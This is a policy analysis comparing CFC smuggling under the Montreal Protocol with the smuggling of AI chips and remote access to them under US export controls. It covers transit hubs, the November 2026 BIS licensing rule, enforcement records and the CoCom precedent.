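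Delays are a good reason to make licensing fast, but a weak reason not to require licenses. Officials could do much of the checking while the builder is still assembling the servers. BIS could also exempt approved buyers with a good record from waiting for approval of each shipment, and spend the time saved on checking new customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform that reviews documents automatically. This would speed up routine cases, though well-made forgeries would probably pass.

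Another option is to confirm shipments after they arrive. Brack and colleagues heard this suggested in the Netherlands to avoid delaying trade while waiting for a reply. It was second best for gas, because a buyer could sell or use it before anyone noticed a problem. It may be the better choice for chips, because the servers often go missing after delivery.

### Licensing under a future AI agreement

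Licensing would have a different purpose if governments agreed to limit AI development, as some researchers want. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. It would combine export controls and production quotas with a worldwide register of chips, checks on buyers, and limits built into the hardware. One such limit is "offline licensing", which would require a chip to have a valid digital license to keep working. This would control how a chip is used after it crosses the border, which an ozone license could not do for a gas.

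If the United States and China both joined an AI agreement, each would want to know how many chips the other had. Import and export licenses would then work much as they were meant to under the ozone treaty, because the importing government would also have a limit to respect. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion. For example, Article 4B of the ozone treaty required licenses but did not require governments to compare them. An AI agreement should require governments to compare licenses and reply promptly to each other from the start, and it should also cover re-exports and transit.

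Border licenses would still miss chips that a country makes and uses at home. The ozone treaty dealt with this by counting production as well as trade. But it counted a yearly flow of gas, whereas chips keep working for years, so an agreement would have to track the total that each country holds:

*chips now = chips at the start + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped*

A country that starts with 1 million chips, makes 200,000, imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 100,000 should end up with 1.35 million. If inspectors find many more, some were imported without a license or made in an undeclared factory. If they find many fewer, some were hidden or smuggled abroad.

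Governments are not close to adopting such a system. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists, and China opposes the current American controls. The starting count of chips might be the hardest figure to settle, because companies that have smuggled chips would be reluctant to admit it. Governments might have to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared at the beginning, or the register would start with the wrong count.

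## Can the countries that goods pass through be brought under control?

The countries that goods pass through can only partly be brought under control. The Montreal Protocol never required governments to control goods in transit, and smugglers sent CFCs through places where officials had no duty to check them. The United States has more power over chips, because its export rules still apply after a chip leaves the country. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licenses for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But American officials still need help from those governments, and smugglers can move to other countries. A Chinese company can also use a chip in Malaysia over a network without moving it.

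### Gas that was only passing through

In the 1990s, a Florida shipper brought more than 3,000 tonnes of CFCs into the United States with papers that falsely recorded the gas as re-exported. Every import had a matching export on paper, so the gas added nothing to recorded American consumption. The Montreal Protocol did not require anyone to confirm with the supposed destination that the gas had arrived.

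Smugglers used Nepal differently. Nepal has no coast, so its sea cargo usually lands at an Indian port and crosses India by road or rail. Traders sent CFCs to Nepal this way, paid its low import tax, and carried the gas back into India over an open border. Nepal used only about 27 tonnes a year, which would fit in two containers. Indian officials could have compared the shipments with that figure, but officially the gas was only passing through India.

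Singapore handled far more. Customs data that Brack and colleagues examined show that it imported 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 in 2004 and exported 2,043 tonnes, not counting trade with Indonesia. Yet it reported consuming only 6.6 tonnes of CFCs that year, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. The treaty's formula for consumption subtracts exports from imports, so one of the region's main trading hubs looked as if it hardly dealt in CFCs. Traders also used Dubai, whose large free trade zones serve the Middle East, South Asia and East Africa.

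Much of this trade was lawful. The difficulty was that officials could not easily separate the lawful part from the rest, partly because they confused two kinds of movement. In a trans-shipment, the goods only pass through the middle country and stay in the port, a bonded warehouse or a railway wagon. In a re-export, the middle country formally imports the goods and later sends them on. The treaty's members decided in 1992 that governments should report the two differently. Suppose China sends 100 tonnes to the Philippines through Singapore:

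| Country | Reports for a trans-shipment | Reports for a re-export |
|---|---|---|
| China | 100 tonnes exported to the Philippines | 100 tonnes exported to Singapore |
| Singapore | Nothing | 100 tonnes imported and 100 tonnes exported |
| Philippines | 100 tonnes imported | 100 tonnes imported |

If China treats a 100-tonne shipment of gas as a sale to Singapore and Singapore treats it as a trans-shipment, China records an export that Singapore never records as an import. In the statistics, this honest mistake looks the same as smuggling. Brack and colleagues thought such confusion was probably widespread, and that smugglers could create it deliberately to hide where their gas came from.

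Officers often had no right to inspect a suspicious shipment. Singapore's officials said they had no legal power to inspect ozone-depleting substances in transit, but they could act on a tip about hazardous waste because the Basel Convention controls its transit. In 2005, about 50 tonnes of HCFC-22 entered Mauritius and left again, and the authorities could not find out which port it went to.

Inspectors can check goods in transit even at a busy port. Customs officers in Rotterdam did not routinely inspect such goods, and traders could move them to another container or even another port. But inspectors from the Dutch environment ministry could take samples at any time, without a tip.

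Officials in Mauritius and South Africa believed that transit was probably the biggest cause of illegal CFC trade. They may have been right, but nobody could test the claim because most countries kept no records of the goods that passed through them.

### Free trade zones

Companies in a free trade zone can store and process goods without going through ordinary customs import. Governments set up these zones to attract employers and often keep inspections and paperwork to a minimum. The Montreal Protocol made no exception for them. Brack and colleagues read the treaty to mean that a country bound by the licensing rule was in breach if it did not license CFCs entering and leaving its zones.

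Many countries did not apply their CFC import rules in free-trade zones. Malaysia treated its zones as outside the country, so its import ban did not apply there, but officers could step in if they had information about a crime. Mauritius had no control over trade in its zones. Its ban on CFC imports made CFC-12 worth twice its face value on the local market, so traders had a strong reason to move gas out of the zones and sell it there.

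The mislabeled refrigerant that St. Kitts tested in 2006 came from the free trade zone on St. Maarten, a Dutch territory in the Caribbean. European territories were supposed to follow the strict timetable for rich countries, but their status was so confused that several became supply points for their neighbors.

Belize, which lies on a transit route between Mexico and Guatemala, showed that a small country could do better. Anyone trading these chemicals in its zones needed a permit for each shipment, including those only passing through. Traders had to report to the ozone office three times a year, and customs could inspect the goods. Brack and colleagues called this "an extremely valuable measure", though they gave no figures for what it caught.

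### What governments did about transit

By 2006, officials had proposed several ways to control trade through transit countries. At a workshop that year, Asian customs and ozone officers suggested banning ozone-depleting substances from free trade zones, or at least banning tampering with their packaging there. China's environment agency wanted to stop transit trade unless there was a practical need for it. It also wanted to end re-exports, partly because middlemen were earning profits that the original exporter could have made.

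Brack and colleagues proposed that the treaty's members act in stages. Members would first define trans-shipment and re-export clearly and settle the status of free trade zones, then measure how much gas was passing through the riskiest regions. Later they could amend the treaty to require licenses for transit, as the Basel Convention and the Kimberley Process for diamonds already did.

In 2007 the members encouraged governments to monitor transit, including through duty-free zones, for example by giving each consignment a unique reference number, but they have never amended Article 4B to require transit licenses. By then, Singapore was already using informal prior consent. It emailed the importing country's ozone office before clearing any export, and stopped several illegal shipments this way. These checks covered re-exports but not trans-shipments, which Singapore still did not monitor.

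### Licenses for five more countries

American law already covered more of a chip's journey than the ozone treaty covered of a cylinder's. Sending a controlled chip from Malaysia to China required a license even if the sender wasn't American. But the first leg, from the United States or Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, often required no license, so BIS had no chance to examine the buyer before the chips left.

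In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule that closes most of that gap. A seller now needs a license to export or re-export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The rule describes the five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

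Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also restores earlier license requirements for three existing groups of countries. These groups have long included the United Arab Emirates, so the rule probably covers Dubai too.

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seller must file monthly reports in return. The exemption makes sense for a large American cloud company building a data center in Malaysia, but smugglers may try to use it too. Prosecutors say smugglers have already bought chips through American companies. The monthly reports will help only if BIS checks some of them against the machines.

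A license requirement also does not guarantee that BIS will spot a bad buyer. The company that ordered the Super Micro servers was real and might have obtained a license. In such a case, the rule helps mainly by requiring the buyer to make specific promises to the US government in advance, which makes any later diversion easier to prove.

The rule also concerns companies that design chips rather than buy them. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent is in a country to which exports need a license. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to set up a design firm in Singapore and have its chips made in Taiwan.

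The rule took effect before the public had commented on it, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS usually writes such rules itself, and it will still have to process the applications.

### Threatening the countries in the middle

The Commerce Department also warns in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider penalties, including restrictions on imports from them, new license requirements for chips, and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

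The Montreal Protocol used trade pressure too. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members later banned imports from those countries of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These bans gave countries a good reason to join. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992.

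| | Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the penalty | Countries outside the treaty | Countries that "tolerate evasion" |
| Who decides | The treaty's members, under agreed terms | The United States |
| What the penalty is | A ban on trade in the controlled chemicals and some products containing them | Possibly import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or lower export control status |
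| How to avoid it | Join, or show that the country meets the treaty's limits anyway | Satisfy American officials |

Article 4 didn't affect most transit countries, because they had already joined the treaty. The treaty had a separate procedure for members that exceeded their limits, but Singapore, a member since 1989, had a low consumption figure that kept it well within its limits. The American threat addresses this weakness because it depends on what a country lets happen rather than on whether it has signed a treaty.

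But Article 4 was more predictable, because a government could read the treaty and know what would end the restrictions. Malaysia cannot join the American controls or vote on them, and it has no obvious way to prove that it does not tolerate evasion. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, because Malaysian factories test and package many chips for American companies.

The threat could discourage hub governments from looking for smugglers. When Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, it showed that someone was using Malaysia as a smuggling route. If BIS counts every seizure as evidence that a government tolerates smuggling, it will punish countries for inspecting shipments, because countries that never inspect them have no seizures to count. BIS would do better to judge governments by how many sites they inspect and how quickly they answer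 questions, and to publish those standards.

### Using a chip without importing it

A CFC smuggler had to deliver the gas, but a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, send its data there and get back a trained model.

For years, American export controls did not cover remote access to computing power. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to receive advanced chips, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent that subsidiary access to them.

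The November rule controls the supply of chips to data centers that offer such rentals, but does not ban the rentals themselves. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a large amount of computing power. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers after buying its chips, its owner or operator must get a license then.

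"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also uses to rate single chips. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is equal to

*12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips*

or 95 eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, about 330 chips would reach it.

A developer could still do serious work within that limit. For example, it could rent just under 760 H200s and, if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about seven and a half months. The largest Chinese developers would want to train bigger models, and faster, so the limit should hinder them more than it hinders a small company.

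A developer might try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centers. The rule therefore counts "linked" data centers together, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. The limit will probably restrict training more than everyday use, because training a single model across several sites would require such close links, while each site can answer users' questions with its own copy of the finished model.

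| Who would use the chips | Is a license needed to supply them? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company's site in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, if the seller files the required reports |
| A Japanese data center renting 2,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A Japanese data center renting 500 H200s to the same developer | No, unless linked sites bring the total above the limit |
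| A Japanese data center renting 2,000 H200s to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that each user of a shop or social network sees. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, and an inspector walking through the data center could not tell which they were doing. The operator would need to examine what its customer was running, which many customers would resist. The ozone treaty's exemption for CFCs used as raw material had a similar weakness.

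Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide these applications case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial to H200s going to data centers that Chinese companies own outside China. Treating rental more leniently makes some sense, because the operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while nobody can easily take back a chip that the customer owns.

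The legal basis may be open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014 would help a company contest them. The license requirement itself looks safer because it applies to the movement or transfer of chips, which BIS has long controlled.

Enforcing the rule on rentals will require different evidence from a smuggling case. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and location checks will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Investigators will need contracts, payment records and logs showing who used the machines. The rule covers indirect access, but a Chinese company can hide behind a middleman that rents the chips and sublets them. In one respect the job is easier than stopping smugglers, because the data center has a fixed address, and its operator keeps records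 and will want to buy more chips.

### What the hub governments do themselves

In July 2025, Malaysia announced that exports, trans-shipments and transit of high-performance American AI chips would require a permit under its Strategic Trade Act. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving the chips if they know, or have reason to suspect, that someone will misuse them. Malaysian officers can therefore act against a shipment that is only passing through, a power that Singapore's officers did not have over CFCs.

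Smugglers who declare chips as "computer parts" will not give the required 30 days' notice. But the rule makes skipping the permit an offense in Malaysia, so Malaysian prosecutors do not have to rely on American law. It also gives honest freight companies a reason to ask what they are carrying.

Singapore has relied more on ordinary criminal law. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. They accused the men of misleading the suppliers about who would finally receive the equipment. The prosecutors need to prove only that the men lied to the suppliers, so the court does not have to enforce American export controls, which Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to do. Other countries that do not want to adopt American rules could do the same.

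Singapore's role in the chip trade is easy to misread, as it was with CFCs. Large amounts of CFCs entered Singapore but hardly showed up in its consumption figure, whereas most of the chips billed there never arrive. Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but less than 2 percent came from products it shipped there. Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore while the servers go straight to another country. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect those servers, but its financial investigators can examine the companies that bought them.

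Singapore's government responded carefully to the November rule. A spokesperson said Singapore did "not condone" companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore and the United States had agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). Singapore also wants to keep "trusted access" to AI hardware (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, 2026).

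The rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). That gives the hubs' governments a reason to cooperate, but only if cooperation gets honest buyers their licenses faster. BIS could offer quicker decisions to countries that let its officers inspect data centers and share their import records.

### Will the smugglers just use another country?

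CFC smugglers changed routes often. As enforcement improved in the United States and Europe, more of the illegal trade appeared in Asia. In 2003, India, Nepal and China agreed to share information about exporters and importers and to hold regular meetings of border officers. By 2006, Indian officers were seizing gas from Bangladesh. Similar seizures went back to 2000, so smugglers had probably been using several routes at once rather than moving to Bangladesh because of the agreement. A smuggler who already has a second route can switch to it quickly.

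Chip smugglers have other routes. C4ADS traced shipments through India, which is not one of the five countries, and SemiAnalysis believes that more smuggled chips leave from the United States than from Asian hubs. The rule on remote access could also push some Chinese companies from renting chips to smuggling them.

It is too early to say whether any of this has happened, since the rule took effect only about two weeks ago. A rise in chip exports to India or the Philippines would not prove it, because honest data center companies may also move to countries where they do not need a license. To tell the difference, BIS would have to compare the number of chips arriving in a country with the number that could be running there.

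Suppose a country's imports rise by 2,000 B300 servers in a year. Each draws about 14.5 kilowatts, so together they would need

*2,000 × 14.5 kW = 29,000 kW*

or 29 megawatts, before cooling. If the country's data centers have added only 10 megawatts for such machines, they can run about 690 of the new servers. The other 1,310 may be waiting for a building to be finished, or they may have gone to China. BIS could ask the buyers to show where they are.

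Chinese trade figures would provide a second check. If China starts to record importing many more servers from the Philippines than the Philippines records exporting to China, smugglers have probably found a new route. If shipments to the five countries fall sharply but smuggled servers do not become scarcer or more expensive in Shenzhen, the chips are probably arriving some other way.

BIS can respond to a new route much faster than the ozone treaty's members could, because the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list without negotiating an amendment. But smugglers may need only a few weeks to set up a company in another country. A worldwide license requirement, like the one the now-repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed, would leave them no unlisted country to move to, though it would burden honest buyers everywhere.

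## What did enforcement and customs cooperation achieve, and can it be repeated?

American prosecutors won more than a hundred convictions and guilty pleas against CFC smugglers, and the illegal trade into the United States shrank. It also shrank in Europe, where courts were far more lenient, so prosecution cannot fully explain the decline. The United States is already prosecuting chip smugglers in much the same way. Cooperation between customs services will be harder to repeat, because it worked when importing countries had agreed to keep CFCs out, and China has not agreed to keep out chips.

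### The American task force

In 1995 the United States set up a task force that included the FBI, customs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department. The tax service also took part, according to *HFC Smuggling* (Welch, 2017). Congress had put an excise tax on CFCs but exempted exports and recycled gas, so smugglers who falsely declared their CFCs as one or the other were also evading tax. In one case, four defendants pleaded guilty to a scheme that had avoided $24 million in tax. But the tax also made legal CFCs more expensive, which gave buyers another reason to prefer smuggled gas.

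In July 1995, a man who had illegally imported 8,400 containers of CFCs through Florida became the first to plead guilty. The task force's Operation Cool Breeze seized more than 500 tons in its first full year. The United States also secured the extradition of a smuggler who had fled to Costa Rica.

The Environmental Investigation Agency gives the results from 1998 to mid-2003:

- 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost at trial.
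- Courts imposed 76 years of imprisonment, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution.
- Officers seized 900 tonnes of CFCs.

The prison terms averaged less than eight months per defendant, though the manager of a Florida shipping firm received a five-year sentence in one of the first major cases.

The seizures were small compared with the trade. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 during 1994 and 1995. At that rate, the 500 tons seized in the first full year would be roughly 6 to 12 percent of a year's smuggled supply. According to Welch, a container of CFCs that cost $35 to produce could sell for $500 in the United States. At those prices, a smuggler could lose nine of every ten containers to customs and still come out $150 ahead, before freight.

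Seizures alone therefore cannot have made smuggling unprofitable. Prison is a more likely deterrent, because a broker can't treat a year in jail as a business expense, as he can with seized gas.

### Europe's slower start

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated illegal trade, mid-1990s | 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 over two years | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year |
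| First big response | Task force, 1995 | Break-up of the Taifun ring, 1997 |
| First result in court | Guilty plea, July 1995 | Taifun director sentenced, 2001 |
| Sentences | 76 years in total for 119 defendants | Two years, suspended, for the director |

European officials missed obvious warnings. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. Russia was still making new CFCs and had no program to encourage the recovery of used ones, so it could hardly have had that much used gas to sell. The shipments went through Britain and ended up on the American black market.

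Taifun imported CFCs and halons for three years before its Belgian customer became suspicious and reported it. Officers then intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. The director received a suspended prison sentence.

American officials later acted on a tip with less effort. When the Environmental Investigation Agency told them that "recycled" gas from South Africa was really new, they stopped issuing import licenses for it, which closed the route without their having to find any cylinders.

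### How customs services followed a shipment

Prosecutors can usually act only against people in their own country, so governments also needed a way to follow suspicious cargo abroad. The World Customs Organization, to which most customs services belong, had helped set up eleven regional intelligence offices by 2006. The first opened in the Asia-Pacific region in 1987. Member countries take turns hosting that office, and others send officers to work there, partly to get to know their counterparts.

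In April 2006 the region's customs chiefs agreed to start Project Sky-Hole Patching, which Brack and colleagues describe in detail. Suppose a suspect company in China sends CFCs to Indonesia through Singapore. The project's rules would work like this:

1. Chinese customs puts the company on a list of high-risk traders and watches for its exports.
2. When the gas leaves, Chinese customs alerts Singapore and asks it to take over the monitoring. It also informs the regional office.
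3. Singapore tells China and the regional office when the gas arrives, and keeps track of it.
4. If the gas is going on to Indonesia, Singapore alerts Indonesian customs and the regional office.
5. If officers find a false declaration along the way, they seize the cargo.

This covered goods in transit, which the treaty's licensing system left out, because each customs service handed the shipment on to the next.

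The first step is the weak point, because nobody monitors a company that is not on the list, and a listed company can change its name, as the Ningbo trader did. Brack and colleagues recommended the project as a model for other regions, but the six-month trial had only just begun, so they were judging its design.

Governments also trained customs officers. In 2003, the UN Environment Programme announced a Green Customs Initiative that combined training on several environmental treaties, and it planned internet courses to reach more people. Combined training made sense because most officers would rarely have seen a CFC shipment. Brack and colleagues estimated that about 100 countries each imported less than one container of CFCs a month in 2004.

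The United States, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia could run a similar system for AI servers. It would suit the chip trade, since servers often reach their declared destination and are then shipped on. But when a server left Malaysia for China, Malaysian customs would have no partner there to take over tracking it. Chinese customs also belongs to the regional network, so the participants would have to keep their list of suspects off that network.

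### What brought the trade down?

Plant closures came too late to explain the decline in CFC smuggling into the United States and Europe. Smuggling was already falling at the end of the 1990s, before Russia or China had shut its plants.

Prosecution explains the decline in smuggling better in the United States than in Europe. If fear of prison had been the main cause, smuggling should have lasted longer in Europe, where the first case came to court in 2001. Something else must have reduced it there, perhaps the EU's new rules against selling and using CFCs, which the Environmental Investigation Agency expected to shrink the black market substantially. Another possible cause is that fewer and fewer machines needed CFCs, which was also true in the United States.

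Some of Europe's decline may also have been only apparent, because smugglers had switched to labeling CFCs as HCFC-22. Customs data showed rising imports of HCFCs from China to Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, even though European factories could still make them. Some of that gas was probably CFC-12 that nobody had tested.

Brack and colleagues credit the decline in smuggling more to enforcement and tighter rules than to falling demand, but nobody has measured each effect separately. The American prosecutions probably reduced smuggling sooner than falling demand alone would have.

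Enforcement and customs cooperation did not put the suppliers out of business. As smuggling fell in rich countries, it rose in developing ones. Many of the buyers there were new, so the increase was not just the old trade rerouted. But Chinese traders who had supplied Europe could use the same methods to sell to these buyers, and American prosecutors had not imprisoned the traders.

Europe's experience with HFCs, a later group of refrigerants, shows that smuggling can surge when demand stays high, even when officials have the CFC trade to learn from. The EU began cutting HFC supply in 2015, and by 2018 prices had reached 6 to 13 times their earlier level. European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes between 2018 and 2020. When Poland and Bulgaria tightened their checks, more smuggled gas came in through Romania.

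The United States set up its HFC task force in 2021, when its own HFC cuts were just beginning. Washington did not repeat this early start from the CFC record for chips, where the big prosecutions came about three years after the first controls.

### What BIS can check

BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS's funding roughly doubled over the same period. Its employees cover every kind of controlled export. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

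The Trump administration has both cut and raised funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that it withheld $20 million, or 10.5 percent of the agency's budget, in March 2025. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) then requested $239 million for defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount. For 2027 the administration has requested $450 million in all. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would be too little. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, seems to agree. He told Congress that enforcement resources should be "orders of magnitude larger" (Ford 2026).

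Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts federal spending on policing export controls in 2025 at $122 million. In his CyberScoop article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), he contrasts that with the billions of dollars at stake in the Super Micro case. The $122 million would buy about 220 B300 servers at American prices.

BIS inspects foreign buyers in two ways. In a pre-license check, officers examine the buyer before BIS approves a sale, and in a post-shipment verification, they look for the goods afterwards. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog reported that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong, and that BIS had not done enough to oversee the process (Commerce Department OIG, 2026).

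Suppose BIS checked exactly 1 percent of shipments, chosen at random, and a company diverted 20 of them. The chance that an officer would check even one is

*1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18*

or 18 percent. BIS can improve on this by choosing suspicious shipments, but a May 2026 audit by Commerce Department OIG (2026) found weaknesses in exactly that step. The auditors were looking at goods that might reach Russia and Belarus. They also criticized how BIS recorded its findings and followed up on violations.

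More checks inside China would do little about smuggled chips, because the smugglers' papers name other countries. The useful places to inspect are Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, and officers need enough time to switch the machines on. Super Micro's buyer allegedly had replicas ready for a Commerce Department visit in December 2025, so more quick visits might mostly give false reassurance.

### Penalties and prosecutions

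The *Annual Report to Congress* of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, an 18-fold increase. BIS can fine a violator about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. David Peters, who runs its enforcement branch, promised Congress in February 2026 to step up action "in all areas", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

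Higher fines are useful against companies that have money and want to stay in business. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) also reports that the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters. That seems shortsighted, because a salesperson who recognizes a front company can stop a shipment that a fine would only punish afterward.

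The closest successor to the CFC task force is the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brings together the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Justice Department, the FBI and other investigators. By early 2025 it had teams in 17 places, and BIS credited it with 15 criminal cases in a year. Those cases covered several countries and many technologies. The CFC task force, which could concentrate on one group of chemicals, secured about 22 convictions or guilty pleas a year.

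Chip cases also take a long time. The servers in the best-documented part of the Super Micro case allegedly went to China in April and May 2025. EconoTimes reports that Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty, will be sentenced in September 2027. By then, someone in China may have used the servers for more than two years.

Other governments have begun to bring their own cases. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges in a case involving 74 servers that allegedly reached China. The servers would be worth about $220 million at the Shenzhen asking price in November. The charges matter beyond that shipment because many chips pass through Taiwan and some of the people who handle them live there, including Steven Chang, the Super Micro defendant who remains at large. Governments that do not want to endorse American policy toward China can still charge smugglers with fraud,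 as Singapore has.

### China has not agreed to keep the chips out

Chinese customs proposed Sky-Hole Patching in 2006. China was then the main source of smuggled CFCs, but it was closing its CFC plants under the treaty, so its officers had a reason to help neighboring countries catch Chinese smugglers. They have no such reason to help the United States catch people bringing Nvidia servers into China.

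Smuggled CFCs could push Indonesia over its limit under the treaty, and Indonesia lost import duty on them, so Indonesian and American officials could both want a shipment seized, though for different reasons. China has no treaty limit on AI chips and its companies want more of them, so it has less reason to help stop the smuggling.

Beijing has also made it harder for Chinese companies to cooperate with American investigators. In 2026 it told businesses to ignore American sanctions on some Chinese oil refineries. A sanctions lawyer quoted by Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, expected the order to make Chinese companies less open with foreign suppliers in general. Presidents Trump and Xi met in May but held no new discussions on chip controls, according to the US Trade Representative.

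China sometimes keeps Nvidia chips out for its own reasons, as the H200s held up in Hong Kong show. So Chinese customs can stop Nvidia hardware when the government wants it to. But those chips arrived openly, under American licenses. Blocking them doesn't stop smuggled Blackwell servers, and it may help smugglers by depriving buyers of a legal alternative.

Beijing might one day crack down on smuggled chips as well, if Huawei and other Chinese designers could meet the demand. But Washington can't count on that, because a crackdown meant to protect Chinese industry could end as soon as that industry fell short.

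### The Cold War precedent

In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to deny the Soviet bloc goods with military uses. Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned items, and the group lasted until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares CoCom's record with the export controls on China.

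| | CFC controls | CoCom | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government at the destination | Had agreed to keep the goods out | Used its spies to get them | Opposes the controls |
| Governments enforcing the rules | Almost every state | 17 members by 1989 | The United States, with uneven help from partners |
| Partners' trade with the target | Not an issue | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |

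The Soviet Union got much of the foreign technology it wanted. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it, and others used front companies and bribed customs officials. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the machines to make them. Toshiba had at first refused, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, so weak enforcement by one partner had given a company in another country a reason to break the rules.

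CoCom probably still slowed the Soviet military. An official who had directed the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither shows how large the lead would have been without controls.

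Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Soviet factories had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new, so they struggled to use or copy the technology that spies brought home. Chinese companies are much better at this. They can also train models on a smuggled server without needing to copy it.

Chip controls may work better than CoCom's controls did, partly because they can leak and still slow China down. A few good machine tools can improve every propeller a shipyard makes, so even a small leak could do lasting damage. An AI server adds only its own computing power, and a company needs thousands of them to train the largest models. Investigators also have better records now, and they can use the chips themselves to help confirm where they are, which was impossible with milling machines in 1987.

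But Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Controls that miss this much smuggling still raise buyers' costs, but they leave buyers with a lot of computing power.

Cooperation is also harder now. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines before partners' rules took effect. Partners also have more to lose, because China can retaliate by cutting off minerals that their industries need.

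American pressure can make this worse. In the early 1980s, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments were furious and told the companies to fulfill their contracts. The November 2026 rule's threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion carries a similar risk. Malaysia and Singapore depend on American chips, so they are less likely to defy Washington openly, but they could do the minimum while claiming to cooperate.

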